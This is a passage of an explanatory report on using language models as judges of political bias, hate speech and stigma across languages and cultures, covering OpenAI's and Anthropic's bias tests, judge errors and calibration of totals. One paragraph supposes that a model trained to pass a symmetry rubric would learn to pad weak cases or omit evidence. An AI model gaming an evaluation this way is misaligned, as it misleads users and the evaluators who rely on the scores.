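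Kennedy, Parker and colleagues then had the models write deliberately slanted summaries of 1,000 other articles, and had Gemini 3 Pro label the summaries. The table shows how often Gemini's labels matched the intended slant of the commercial models' summaries.

| | Left-wing summaries labelled Left | Right-wing summaries labelled Right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
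| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Either the models write right-wing summaries with a weaker slant, or Gemini has a higher threshold for labelling a text Right. The second explanation would be the opposite of the predicted error, since a model whose centre is too far left should detect right-wing slant easily and miss left-wing slant. The first seems more likely, and it is a lean in how models write. If so, testing a model on partisan articles it wrote itself, as in the 2025 study, would be a poor way to measure how it judges other people's articles.

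A model can also judge one side more harshly without any political leaning. Banik and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels for headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and the Palestinians with those of three researchers. Without guidelines, GPT-5's kappa with the researchers was 0.34. The models they tested often confused a quoted speaker's views with the author's, as GPT-4 had with the Wikipedia sentence about Obama. This mistake makes a model harsher on whichever side's newspapers quote abusive officials more often.

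### Rating outlets by name

Some auditors ask a model about a news outlet instead of its articles. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three open models rate 47 outlets, 27 American and 20 German, for political bias and credibility. They compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers served as the experts, and with surveys that reported each political camp's answers separately. The table gives rank correlations for the American outlets, where 1 means two groups put the outlets in the same order and −1 means the opposite order.

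| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on political bias | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Experts on political bias | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Models on credibility | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Experts on credibility | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

Republicans, Democrats, experts and models largely agree about which outlets are further left. They disagree about which outlets deserve trust, and on that question the models are closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This fits the Labour voter's case, since it is easier to agree on which side a text favours than on whether it is good. A model's answer is probably more reliable when an auditor asks which way an article slants than when the auditor asks whether it is credible or fair.

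The experts have their own standard. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* that Media Bias/Fact Check defines left-wing and right-wing positions in 16 policy areas, including abortion, gun rights and voter ID. These are mostly American disputes. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that the definitions may not suit German outlets, although the models agreed closely with the experts and with every political camp on those outlets' political bias.

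The models may agree closely with the experts partly because they memorized published ratings. One model, GPT-OSS, named a rating service such as AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations, and the others could have learned the ratings without naming the source. Recalling that a website called an outlet right-wing is different from finding the slant in an unsigned article, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would judge one. Like the correlations reported for the Media Bias Detector, they don't show where a model puts the political centre.

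### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

AI companies have their own reasons to measure political bias. OpenAI published a test for it in October 2025, and Anthropic published another in November, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Both tests use a judge model to decide which chatbot answers are biased, so a political lean in the judge could distort the results.

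OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, each written from a different political angle. One neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one includes the complaint that "our country is being invaded". OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checks for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own and covering only one side of a dispute.

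OpenAI based the rubric on its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, and used them to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions. It reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and that strongly charged liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The announcement gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people. Even the reference answers did not score zero for bias, so OpenAI's test has the same problem as PoliticsBench, where text written to be neutral was also not scored as neutral.

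Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares two answers, so it does not need a neutral text. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, for example one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both answers and decided which was better or whether they were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if Claude gave "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

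Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude did not rank its own company's models first, which is reassuring. But the comparison was not quite fair, since the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. The percentages also don't show which side a model favors. Llama 4 gave unequal answers to about a third of the pairs, and its score would be the same whether the better answers went to the left, the right or each side equally.

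Comparing answers does not remove the effect of a grader's leanings either. Suppose a grader finds left-wing arguments slightly more persuasive than most readers do. It will fail some equal pairs because the left-wing answer seems better. It will also pass some pairs in which the right-wing answer is stronger, because the two seem equal. Testing the grader on a pair of essays written by people, which readers from both parties have judged evenly matched, would reveal this tilt.

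Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models using the same rubric. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people doing a similar task agreed with one another on 85%. Because most pairs were rated even-handed, Sonnet and GPT-5 would have agreed on about 82% of all pairs by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the code and documentation for the test, gives kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus.

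The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the most failures to find. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to two kinds of pairs that Claude failed but GPT-5 sometimes passed. In the first, one answer only called the issue complex and said people disagreed, without making the case the user had asked for. In the second, one side got a noticeably better argument. The graders had the same rubric but set different thresholds, much as the judges of Wikipedia and Grokipedia did. Anthropic has published the rubric and the prompts, so a critic who prefers a different threshold can rerun the test. Anthropic also acknowledges in its announcement that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures might give quite different results.

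### Could the lean be accuracy?

Defenders of the models sometimes reply that the facts support the left's position on some questions, so an accurate model will seem left-wing. On this view, a model that marks down an article for denying that human activity warms the climate is judging correctly, and shifting its judgments to the right would make them worse.

Early evidence seemed to support the view that a model's political leanings affect its verdicts. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then had them score political statements. The models tended to score left-leaning statements higher, although they were trained only to reward truth.

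Some of the political statements, though, were value judgments rather than factual claims. Khetan and Khetan reproduce one, that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. Many people on the left and the right agree with it, but no fact-checker could rule it true, because it is a claim about what the law ought to be. A reward model that favours such statements after training on facts has learned something besides the facts, perhaps from the topics or style of the true statements it saw. Fulay and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that training for accuracy can produce a political lean, but not that the lean is accurate.

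Wenzel Neves and colleagues apply a version of the accuracy defence to news outlets, suggesting that models and Democrats may rate the same outlets as credible because both agree with experts who check facts. However, the experts' credibility ratings matched independents' slightly better than Democrats' (0.77 against 0.72). Models that simply followed the experts should therefore match both groups about equally well, but the models' ratings hardly matched independents' at all.

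The figures also can't all describe one set of model ratings. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.84 with the experts' and the experts' correlate at 0.77 with independents', then the model's must correlate with independents' by at least

0.84 × 0.77 − √((1 − 0.84²) × (1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.30

The highest figure for any of the three models was 0.14, probably because the prompts used each survey's own scale, so the models rated "factual reporting" for the comparison with experts and "trustworthiness" for the comparison with the public. If so, the models answered the two questions substantially differently, and their accuracy on factual reporting can't explain whose trustworthiness ratings theirs resemble.

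The accuracy defence is strongest on questions that evidence can settle, and requiring symmetry on those questions can do harm. Under Anthropic's rubric, the grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. If a user asks what research supports each side and one side has much more of it, an honest chatbot has to give unequal answers, and the grader may mark it down. A model trained to pass would learn to pad the weaker case or leave out evidence for the stronger one.

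An accurate article can still be slanted, and many political questions combine facts with values. Economists can estimate how many jobs a minimum wage of 4,000 francs would eliminate, but how many is too many depends on values. An article that accepts global warming but opposes a carbon tax may contain no factual errors. If a model marks it down along with an article that denies global warming, the model is judging more than accuracy.

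To test whether a model's political leanings affect its verdicts, an auditor could start with 100 sets of facts that fact-checkers have confirmed. For each set, the auditor would commission one article from a left-wing writer and one from a right-wing writer, neither of whom may add or contradict a fact. Readers from both parties would then discard the pairs in which one article is more heavily slanted than the other. If 80 pairs remain, and the model calls 20 of the left-wing articles and 36 of the right-wing articles biased, the writers' accuracy can't explain the difference of 16.

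## The same text judged in different languages and cultures

Readers from two American parties can check whether a pair of articles is evenly matched because they share a language and follow the same politics, but an audit that spans countries has no such group of readers. When Asserson's team compared the BBC's English and Arabic services, GPT-4 scored the Arabic articles in translation, so its answers depended partly on the translator's word choices. Scoring the originals would have avoided that, but GPT-4 might then have applied a different threshold to each language.

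An auditor separately chooses the language of the prompt, the language of the text, and the culture whose norms the model should apply. For an Arabic article, the auditor can write the instructions in Arabic or English, provide the original or a translation, and tell the model to judge as a reader in Cairo would. Any combination is possible, such as English instructions that ask for an Egyptian reader's view of the Arabic original. Studies often change two of these at once, so nobody can tell which one changed the verdict.

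### Changing only the language of the instructions

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check the same Korean support conversations against 12 rules, such as one requiring the helper to ask about the client's situation before giving advice. Each model received every rule once in Korean and once in English. The verdict changed with the language in 10.8% of cases when the rule was a plain positive statement, and in about 15% when it contained a negation, a condition or an exception. Most of the models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers repeated a request, so chance explains only part of these changes.

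Much of the trouble came from negatively worded rules. One rule required the counsellor to close with a summary, and its negated version said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Given the Korean version of that sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the summary but still judged that the counsellor had broken the rule. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 rarely made this mistake. Bias policies contain many negatively worded rules because they mostly tell writers what not to do, so an auditor working in Korean would do well to rephrase them as positive requirements. Han and Kim had no human labels, and Claude drafted all the rules without a person reviewing them, so some of the changed verdicts may come from imperfect translations of the rules.

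Other tests suggest that inconsistency across languages is a general problem. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that switching the language flipped 10% to 14% of a judge's verdicts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an evaluation of five judges across 25 languages in which Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged about 0.3. Agreement was lower in languages with less training data.

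### Mental health stigma in English and Chinese

Changed verdicts are more worrying when most of them change in the same direction. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) asked GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B whether conversations between a user and a chatbot contained stigmatising content. The conversations were about Avery, a fictional person with symptoms of mental illness. The models judged every conversation 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and the researchers took the majority answer for each language.

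| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: stigmatising conversations it flagged | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o: flags that were correct | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3: stigmatising conversations it flagged | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3: flags that were correct | 93.0% | 92.7% |

Out of 1,000 stigmatising conversations, Qwen3 would miss about 105 more in Chinese than in English. The share of flags that were correct hardly changed, so the models were less likely to flag conversations in Chinese overall. A second task, rating the severity of depression in social media posts, showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, and Qwen3 did so for 46 and 17.

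Xu and Hu also gave the models psychological questionnaires that measure stigma, and most of the answers were more stigmatising in Chinese. On a scale about the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, a difference of 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for Qwen3. A more stigmatising attitude in Chinese does not readily explain why the models overlooked more stigma in that language. GPT-4o's answers shifted four times as much as Qwen3's on that scale, but its detection of stigma fell by less than half as much. As with the Swiss referendums, a model's questionnaire answers were a poor guide to its decisions.

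The experiment changed the language of the instructions and the conversations together, so the translation may have softened some remarks. With a different translation, the effects went in the same direction but differed in size. Answers in both languages were also scored against labels for the English originals. Chinese readers might not consider all the same sentences stigmatising. If so, some of the missed conversations would reflect a different standard rather than an error.

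### Does a language bring its culture with it?

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, varied language and culture separately. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy, and asked how depressed the friend was, from 0 to 100. They presented the scenario in English or Chinese and told the model to answer like someone who had grown up in the United States or in China.

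English raised ChatGPT's rating by 1.5 points, while the American background lowered it by 2.3. If English worked by making ChatGPT answer more like an American, both changes should have moved the rating in the same direction. These are small shifts on a single message, so their direction matters more than their size. DeepSeek's ratings differed greatly between languages, averaging about 63 in English, but oddly it answered exactly 40 every time in Chinese.

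In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) held the user's stated country constant and found that writing in the local language made Claude's personal advice slightly more favourable to family and community, and Gemini's slightly more favourable to individual choice. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas that people had annotated in their own languages, and the models' decisions had only sparse and inconsistent links to those people's values. Writing an audit prompt in Hindi therefore won't necessarily make a model apply Indian norms.

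The language a model writes in affects which stereotypes it produces. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added unusually often. Then 247 people in Britain rated how harmful these associations were. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Other associations, such as that of women with administrative work, appeared in every language.

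These results describe what models write. They suggest that a model judging text might also treat different stereotypes as normal in different languages, although it can recognise a stereotype that it would have used itself. When the same models rated the associations for harm, their ratings correlated with the British panel's at 0.62. They rated stereotypes about religion, immigration status and income as slightly less harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. Because the panel was British, this doesn't show how the models' judgments would compare with those of people in Delhi or Cairo. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from one country to reduce disagreement, but British raters may have missed insults that only local readers would recognise.

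### Emails by learners of Japanese

A writer's background can also affect a verdict when the language and the instructions stay the same. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request, along with native speakers' rewrites of each email with the same content. The researchers showed single emails to 1,536 native speakers without telling them who had written the email, and had them rate the writer from 1 to 5 on status (intelligent, competent, educated), solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) and fluency.

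They rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. The fluency gap seems fair, since the learners' Japanese was less fluent. The other two are harder to defend, because a grammatical slip in a request for more time is weak evidence of how intelligent or considerate the writer is.

All six models that rated the emails also marked the learners down on all three measures. GPT-5.4's penalties were 0.95 for fluency, 0.62 for status and about 0.22 for solidarity. Every model penalised the learners less on solidarity than people did. The models rated learners differently depending on their first language (English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish), while the human raters showed no significant difference. That contrast may be partly statistical, because people's ratings vary a lot, which can hide small differences, and one of the human tests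 came close to significance.

An auditor reading the models' written explanations would not have noticed the status penalty. The explanations often mentioned grammar and fluency but seldom the writer's competence, even though competence scores had dropped. Removing the writer's name wouldn't help either, since the prompt never included it.

The same thing could happen with vocabulary that readers associate with a particular group. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied Dutch street language, which borrows words such as *doekoe* (money) from Surinamese. Dutch participants associated its words with people with a migration background. The language models did too, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. Neither experiment asked for a verdict of bias, but an audit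 that scores tone or credibility could mark down a columnist for using such words.

### One political scale for forty newspapers

Auditors had little to check such labels against, as an early attempt to place the world's press on common scales shows. In May 2024, Buscemi and Proverbio collected 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries for *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*. Two versions of ChatGPT and two of Gemini scored each article from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a libertarian-to-authoritarian scale. The prompt required them to give a score even when unsure.

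The four models placed the world's press differently on the economic and social scales. ChatGPT-4 put most articles at the exact centre of both. Gemini Pro gave 35% of them the most left-wing and most libertarian score possible, while its successor, Gemini Pro 1.5, placed most newspapers on the economic right and the authoritarian side. These models are long out of date, and some of the disagreement probably arose because they had to score articles with no political content. The software had selected articles by their length and the length of their web addresses.

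The researchers had a general position for each newspaper but no human labels for individual articles. They couldn't verify the position of seven of the 40 newspapers. All seven are outside Europe and North America, and they include the *Times of India*, Nigeria's *Punch* and Pakistan's *Dawn*.

Better models would still need a definition of left and right for each country. An editorial in favour of tax-funded hospitals is left-wing in the United States and unremarkable in Britain, where the Conservatives also support the National Health Service. Politicians also combine positions differently from country to country. American politicians who want more generous welfare usually support abortion rights, whereas Poland's Law and Justice party expanded child benefits and opposes abortion. The second scale helps with Poland, but neither scale covers the main division in Taiwanese politics, which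 is over relations with China.

"Left" and "right" are closer in meaning between some countries than between others. In a study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, models, experts and German readers largely agreed on which German outlets are further left. A ranking of newspapers within one country is therefore easier to defend than a claim that Pakistan's *Dawn* is to the left of the *Chicago Tribune*.

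### People in different countries disagree too

Matching human judgment can't settle which standard a model should use across countries, because people in different countries disagree. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), five people in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 English posts as hate or not, and the majority decided each country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often (83.7%), and those from Singapore and South Africa least often (74%).

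Nationality explains less of the disagreement than the 56.2% figure suggests. When the researchers formed panels of five at random from all the raters, two panels agreed 81% of the time, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries, so most of the disagreement would exist without any national differences. However, the gap between Singapore and South Africa is much too large to be chance.

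That gap also limits how well a single judge can do. On the 26% of posts where Singapore and South Africa differ, any yes-or-no verdict matches one country and contradicts the other. The judge's average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed

(100% + 74%) / 2 = 87%

GPT-4, the most accurate model in the 2023 test, matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. The difference persisted on posts where a country's raters were unanimous, so inconsistent labels from Singapore don't fully explain it.

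*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to judge hate speech and the acceptability of everyday behaviour, such as telling a woman what to do. On behaviour, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.74 with those of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.47 with those of people from Latin America. Part of that difference is noise, because the English-speaking group's averages drew on about 28 ratings per behaviour and the Latin American group's on only about one. But the answers of people from the countries that the researchers group as Confucian also correlated with GPT-4's at 0.74, despite fewer than two ratings per behaviour, so noise doesn't explain the whole difference and GPT-4's standard wasn't simply Western.

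### One standard everywhere, or a local one?

A company that audits texts worldwide could apply one standard, which makes the results comparable and gives every author the same rule, but that standard can miss abuse that people in other countries recognize. One post in the five-country collection complains about "special treatment" and uses a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The Australian, British and South African panels called it hate speech, but the American and Singaporean panels did not, so a global audit built on American labels would pass it. Santy and colleagues give another example, "presstitute", an Indian insult that combines "press" and "prostitute". A toxicity detector built around American English can miss this word, and an audit that missed it would be of little use for finding attacks on Indian journalists.

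The company could instead use each country's own standard. Another post says that the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays is "kinda sickening" and isn't going to stop. The Australian and British panels called this hate speech, but the Singaporean panel did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, about one in seven residents, so nearly half of randomly chosen five-person panels would include no Malays. Following the local standard in this case means letting a majority decide whether an insult to a minority counts as hate speech.

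The judgments of the two posts go wrong for different reasons. The Americans may not have known the Australian word, and an auditor can fix that by giving the judge a local glossary while keeping one rule for everyone. Singapore's raters knew who Malays are, so a glossary would not change their verdict. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) offers some support for combining a shared rule with local knowledge. In Singapore's online hate, the groups under attack differed noticeably between English, Chinese and Malay, while the moral language of the attacks differed much less. However, agreement between the models labelling the posts reached a kappa of only about 0.42, so Ferrara drew no conclusions about how common hate was in each language.

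An audit of legal compliance must follow local law, and *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that laws on hate speech vary strongly between countries. For example, denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. For an audit of fairness, a shared rule applied with local knowledge seems a better starting point, as long as the auditor says whose rule it is. Where people who understand a text equally well still disagree, the auditor can report each group's verdict.

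### Asking a model to judge as a local would

Hiring raters in every country is expensive, so auditors may want to have a model play them instead. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give the answers of people in 13 countries to 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tried four prompts: the question in the local language, the same question with the user's country added, an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and a request to predict how such a person would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps between the models' ordinary answers in English and the survey responses were between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced these gaps, with negative numbers where the gap grew.

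| | Local language | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language barely helped and sometimes made things worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because a model gives one answer while people in a country give different ones. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that correctly picks yes still has a gap of 0.38. The models improved most on religion and gender roles, and had more difficulty with democracy and trust in institutions, which matter more in an audit of political news.

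Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that telling a model to answer for a particular country moved seven of eight models closer to that country's survey results. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts found by search software work better than hand-written ones in most settings.

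A model may also have an outdated idea of a country. By Jeripity Venkata's measure, Japan was the most individualist of ten countries in recent surveys, but all three models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than those surveys would predict. A model that made the same mistake when auditing writing could call an article about a Japanese woman leaving her marriage provocative when most readers in Japan would find it ordinary.

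Surveys of values are only indirect evidence of how models judge texts, and the direct evidence is older and less encouraging. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether posts were hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with Singapore's raters fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) gave Llama 2 personas for labelling hate speech and found that the personas didn't correspond directly to individual human annotators. Current models may do better. An auditor can test this by asking one to predict how Singaporean readers would judge a few hundred posts, then having Singaporeans, including Malays, label the same posts.

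## Measuring and correcting a judge model's errors

Comparing a model's predictions with Singaporeans' own labels would also reveal errors unrelated to Singapore or politics. A judge model may change its verdict because of the order in which it reads two texts, the length of one, or a few typing mistakes. An auditor can prevent some of these errors and use human labels to estimate how much the rest distort the totals.

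### Errors that have nothing to do with politics

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Typed models are tempting for large audits because they are cheap. A typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question, then picked again after the researchers had changed something that shouldn't matter. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted those:

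excess = share of verdicts that change with the edit − share that change on a plain repeat

The best-known error is favouring a text for its position, usually when the two texts are closely matched. Swapping the order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two older language models, beyond the changes seen when the same comparison was repeated, but at most 6% for the 2026 language models. All eight typed models still had the problem, and the worst changed 24% of its verdicts. Order matters only when a judge reads two texts together, such as two newspapers' reports of one event. Asking in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the effect.

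A judge may also mistake length for thoroughness. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. The newest language models in the October tests marked padding down. In an audit of human writing, a longer article also gives a judge more chances to wrongly object. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of sentences, and one objection is enough to flag an article, it will flag 18% of neutral 20-sentence articles and 55% of neutral 80-sentence ones.

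A judge model can rely on majority opinion instead of assessing the text itself. When Lukassen and colleagues added a note that most people preferred the worse answer, five typed models were clearly biased by it, but none of the 2026 language models was. One of those language models, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6% of its verdicts, while two typed models built on it changed 26% and 27%. An auditor who gives a judge a whole web page may be supplying similar information through the comments and share counts, and can avoid this by sending only the article.

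A judge model can rate a text higher because headings and bullet points make it look organised. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings and lists. On 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges were choosing the better answer, not the less biased one, so formatting might affect an audit less. But removing it does no harm, and keeps a newsletter full of headings from having an advantage over a plain column.

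Models also tend to score text higher when they find its wording predictable, and model-written text is usually predictable to other models too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five older models chose between product descriptions by people and by models. They picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Across products, research abstracts and film summaries, a model's extra preference for its own writing was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that model judges with no information about the authors showed a similar preference for AI-written stories, which human raters did not share.

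This preference matters most when an audit compares human writing with AI writing or AI-polished human writing. For example, it should have helped Grokipedia against Wikipedia, so it can't explain why all four judges in Vlahos and colleagues' audit found Grokipedia more biased. If people wrote all the texts unaided, the preference matters less, though it may still favour conventional prose over an unusual voice.

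For human writing, tone may be the biggest problem. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were about as vulnerable. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. An auditor who enforces a rule against emotive language needs the judge to respond to tone. But if the standard is whether a column represents its opponents fairly, an angry column can meet it, and a judge that penalizes anger will wrongly fail the column.

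The probabilities that typed models return partly predict these errors. Excluding the tests of tone and of citations added to the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Auditors could send the uncertain cases to a person. Sending them to another model would help less, because the two kinds of judge mostly changed their verdicts on the same prompts.

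### Typing mistakes that look like bias

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, examined a problem that particularly affects human writing. They wrote 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. They combined each question with 91 pairs of names and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer all 3,822 versions. Four judges decided whether each answer pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers counted "neither" as neutral and the other two verdicts as biased.

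Software then altered the answers, and the judges evaluated them again. In one condition, it misspelt about 30% of the words, which the researchers consider close to real social media posts. In another, it also added slang and removed punctuation and capitals. The table shows how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | All damage: neutral to biased | All damage: biased to neutral |
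|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

Llama had labeled 55% of the clean answers neutral, so typos turned about 11% of its neutral verdicts into biased ones and only about 0.1% of its biased verdicts into neutral ones. If typos only made Llama less accurate, it should have made both kinds of error. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to follow a whole passage to find it neutral, but can find it biased because of one phrase that is still readable. For GPT-5.4, the two directions did not differ significantly.

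An audit that uses a small judge to compare readers' comments with edited articles could therefore find more bias in the comments just because nobody had proofread them. The size of this error would also depend on the subject of the comments. Across the four judges, the combined damage created 102 biased verdicts on questions about religion, 101 on disability and 39 on gender.

The experiment is a limited guide to real posts. A model wrote the answers, software added the mistakes, and nobody checked whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype targets. Some judges may have had trouble matching misspelt names. Still, an auditor can easily repeat the test by adding typos to a few hundred clean texts and counting how many verdicts change.

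### Correcting the total

Errors like these add up when an auditor counts labels. *BAIT* (2026) had people and models search news articles for passages likely to trigger cognitive biases in readers. The models found negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, in 39 articles on average, compared with 23 in the human labels. An auditor who published the models' count would overstate the total by about 70%. For hindsight bias, the models undercounted, averaging 7.5 articles compared with 11 in the human labels.

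Calibration corrects such totals using a sample of texts that people have labelled. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of texts the human panel calls biased that the judge also flags. Specificity, q0, is the share of texts the panel calls unbiased that the judge does not flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

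Let θ be the share of all the texts that the panel would call biased, and p the share that the judge flags. The judge's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms, which gives the first line below. Solving it for θ gives the second:

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

The first line also shows why raw counts mislead most when bias is rare. If only 5% of articles are biased, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 will flag 33% of them (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95), and most of its flags will be false alarms. If more than 75% are biased, the same judge's count will be too low.

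The corrected rate needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the samples. The uncertainty comes from three limited samples, which are the texts the judge audited, the texts the panel called biased, used to estimate sensitivity, and the texts the panel called unbiased, used to estimate specificity. Running the judge on another million articles reduces only the uncertainty from the first sample, and reducing the rest requires people to label more texts. The formula divides all of this uncertainty by q1 + q0 − 1, so a less accurate judge produces a wider interval.

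Lee and colleagues checked the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true result 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too imprecise for most comparisons between newspapers.

### One judge, two panels

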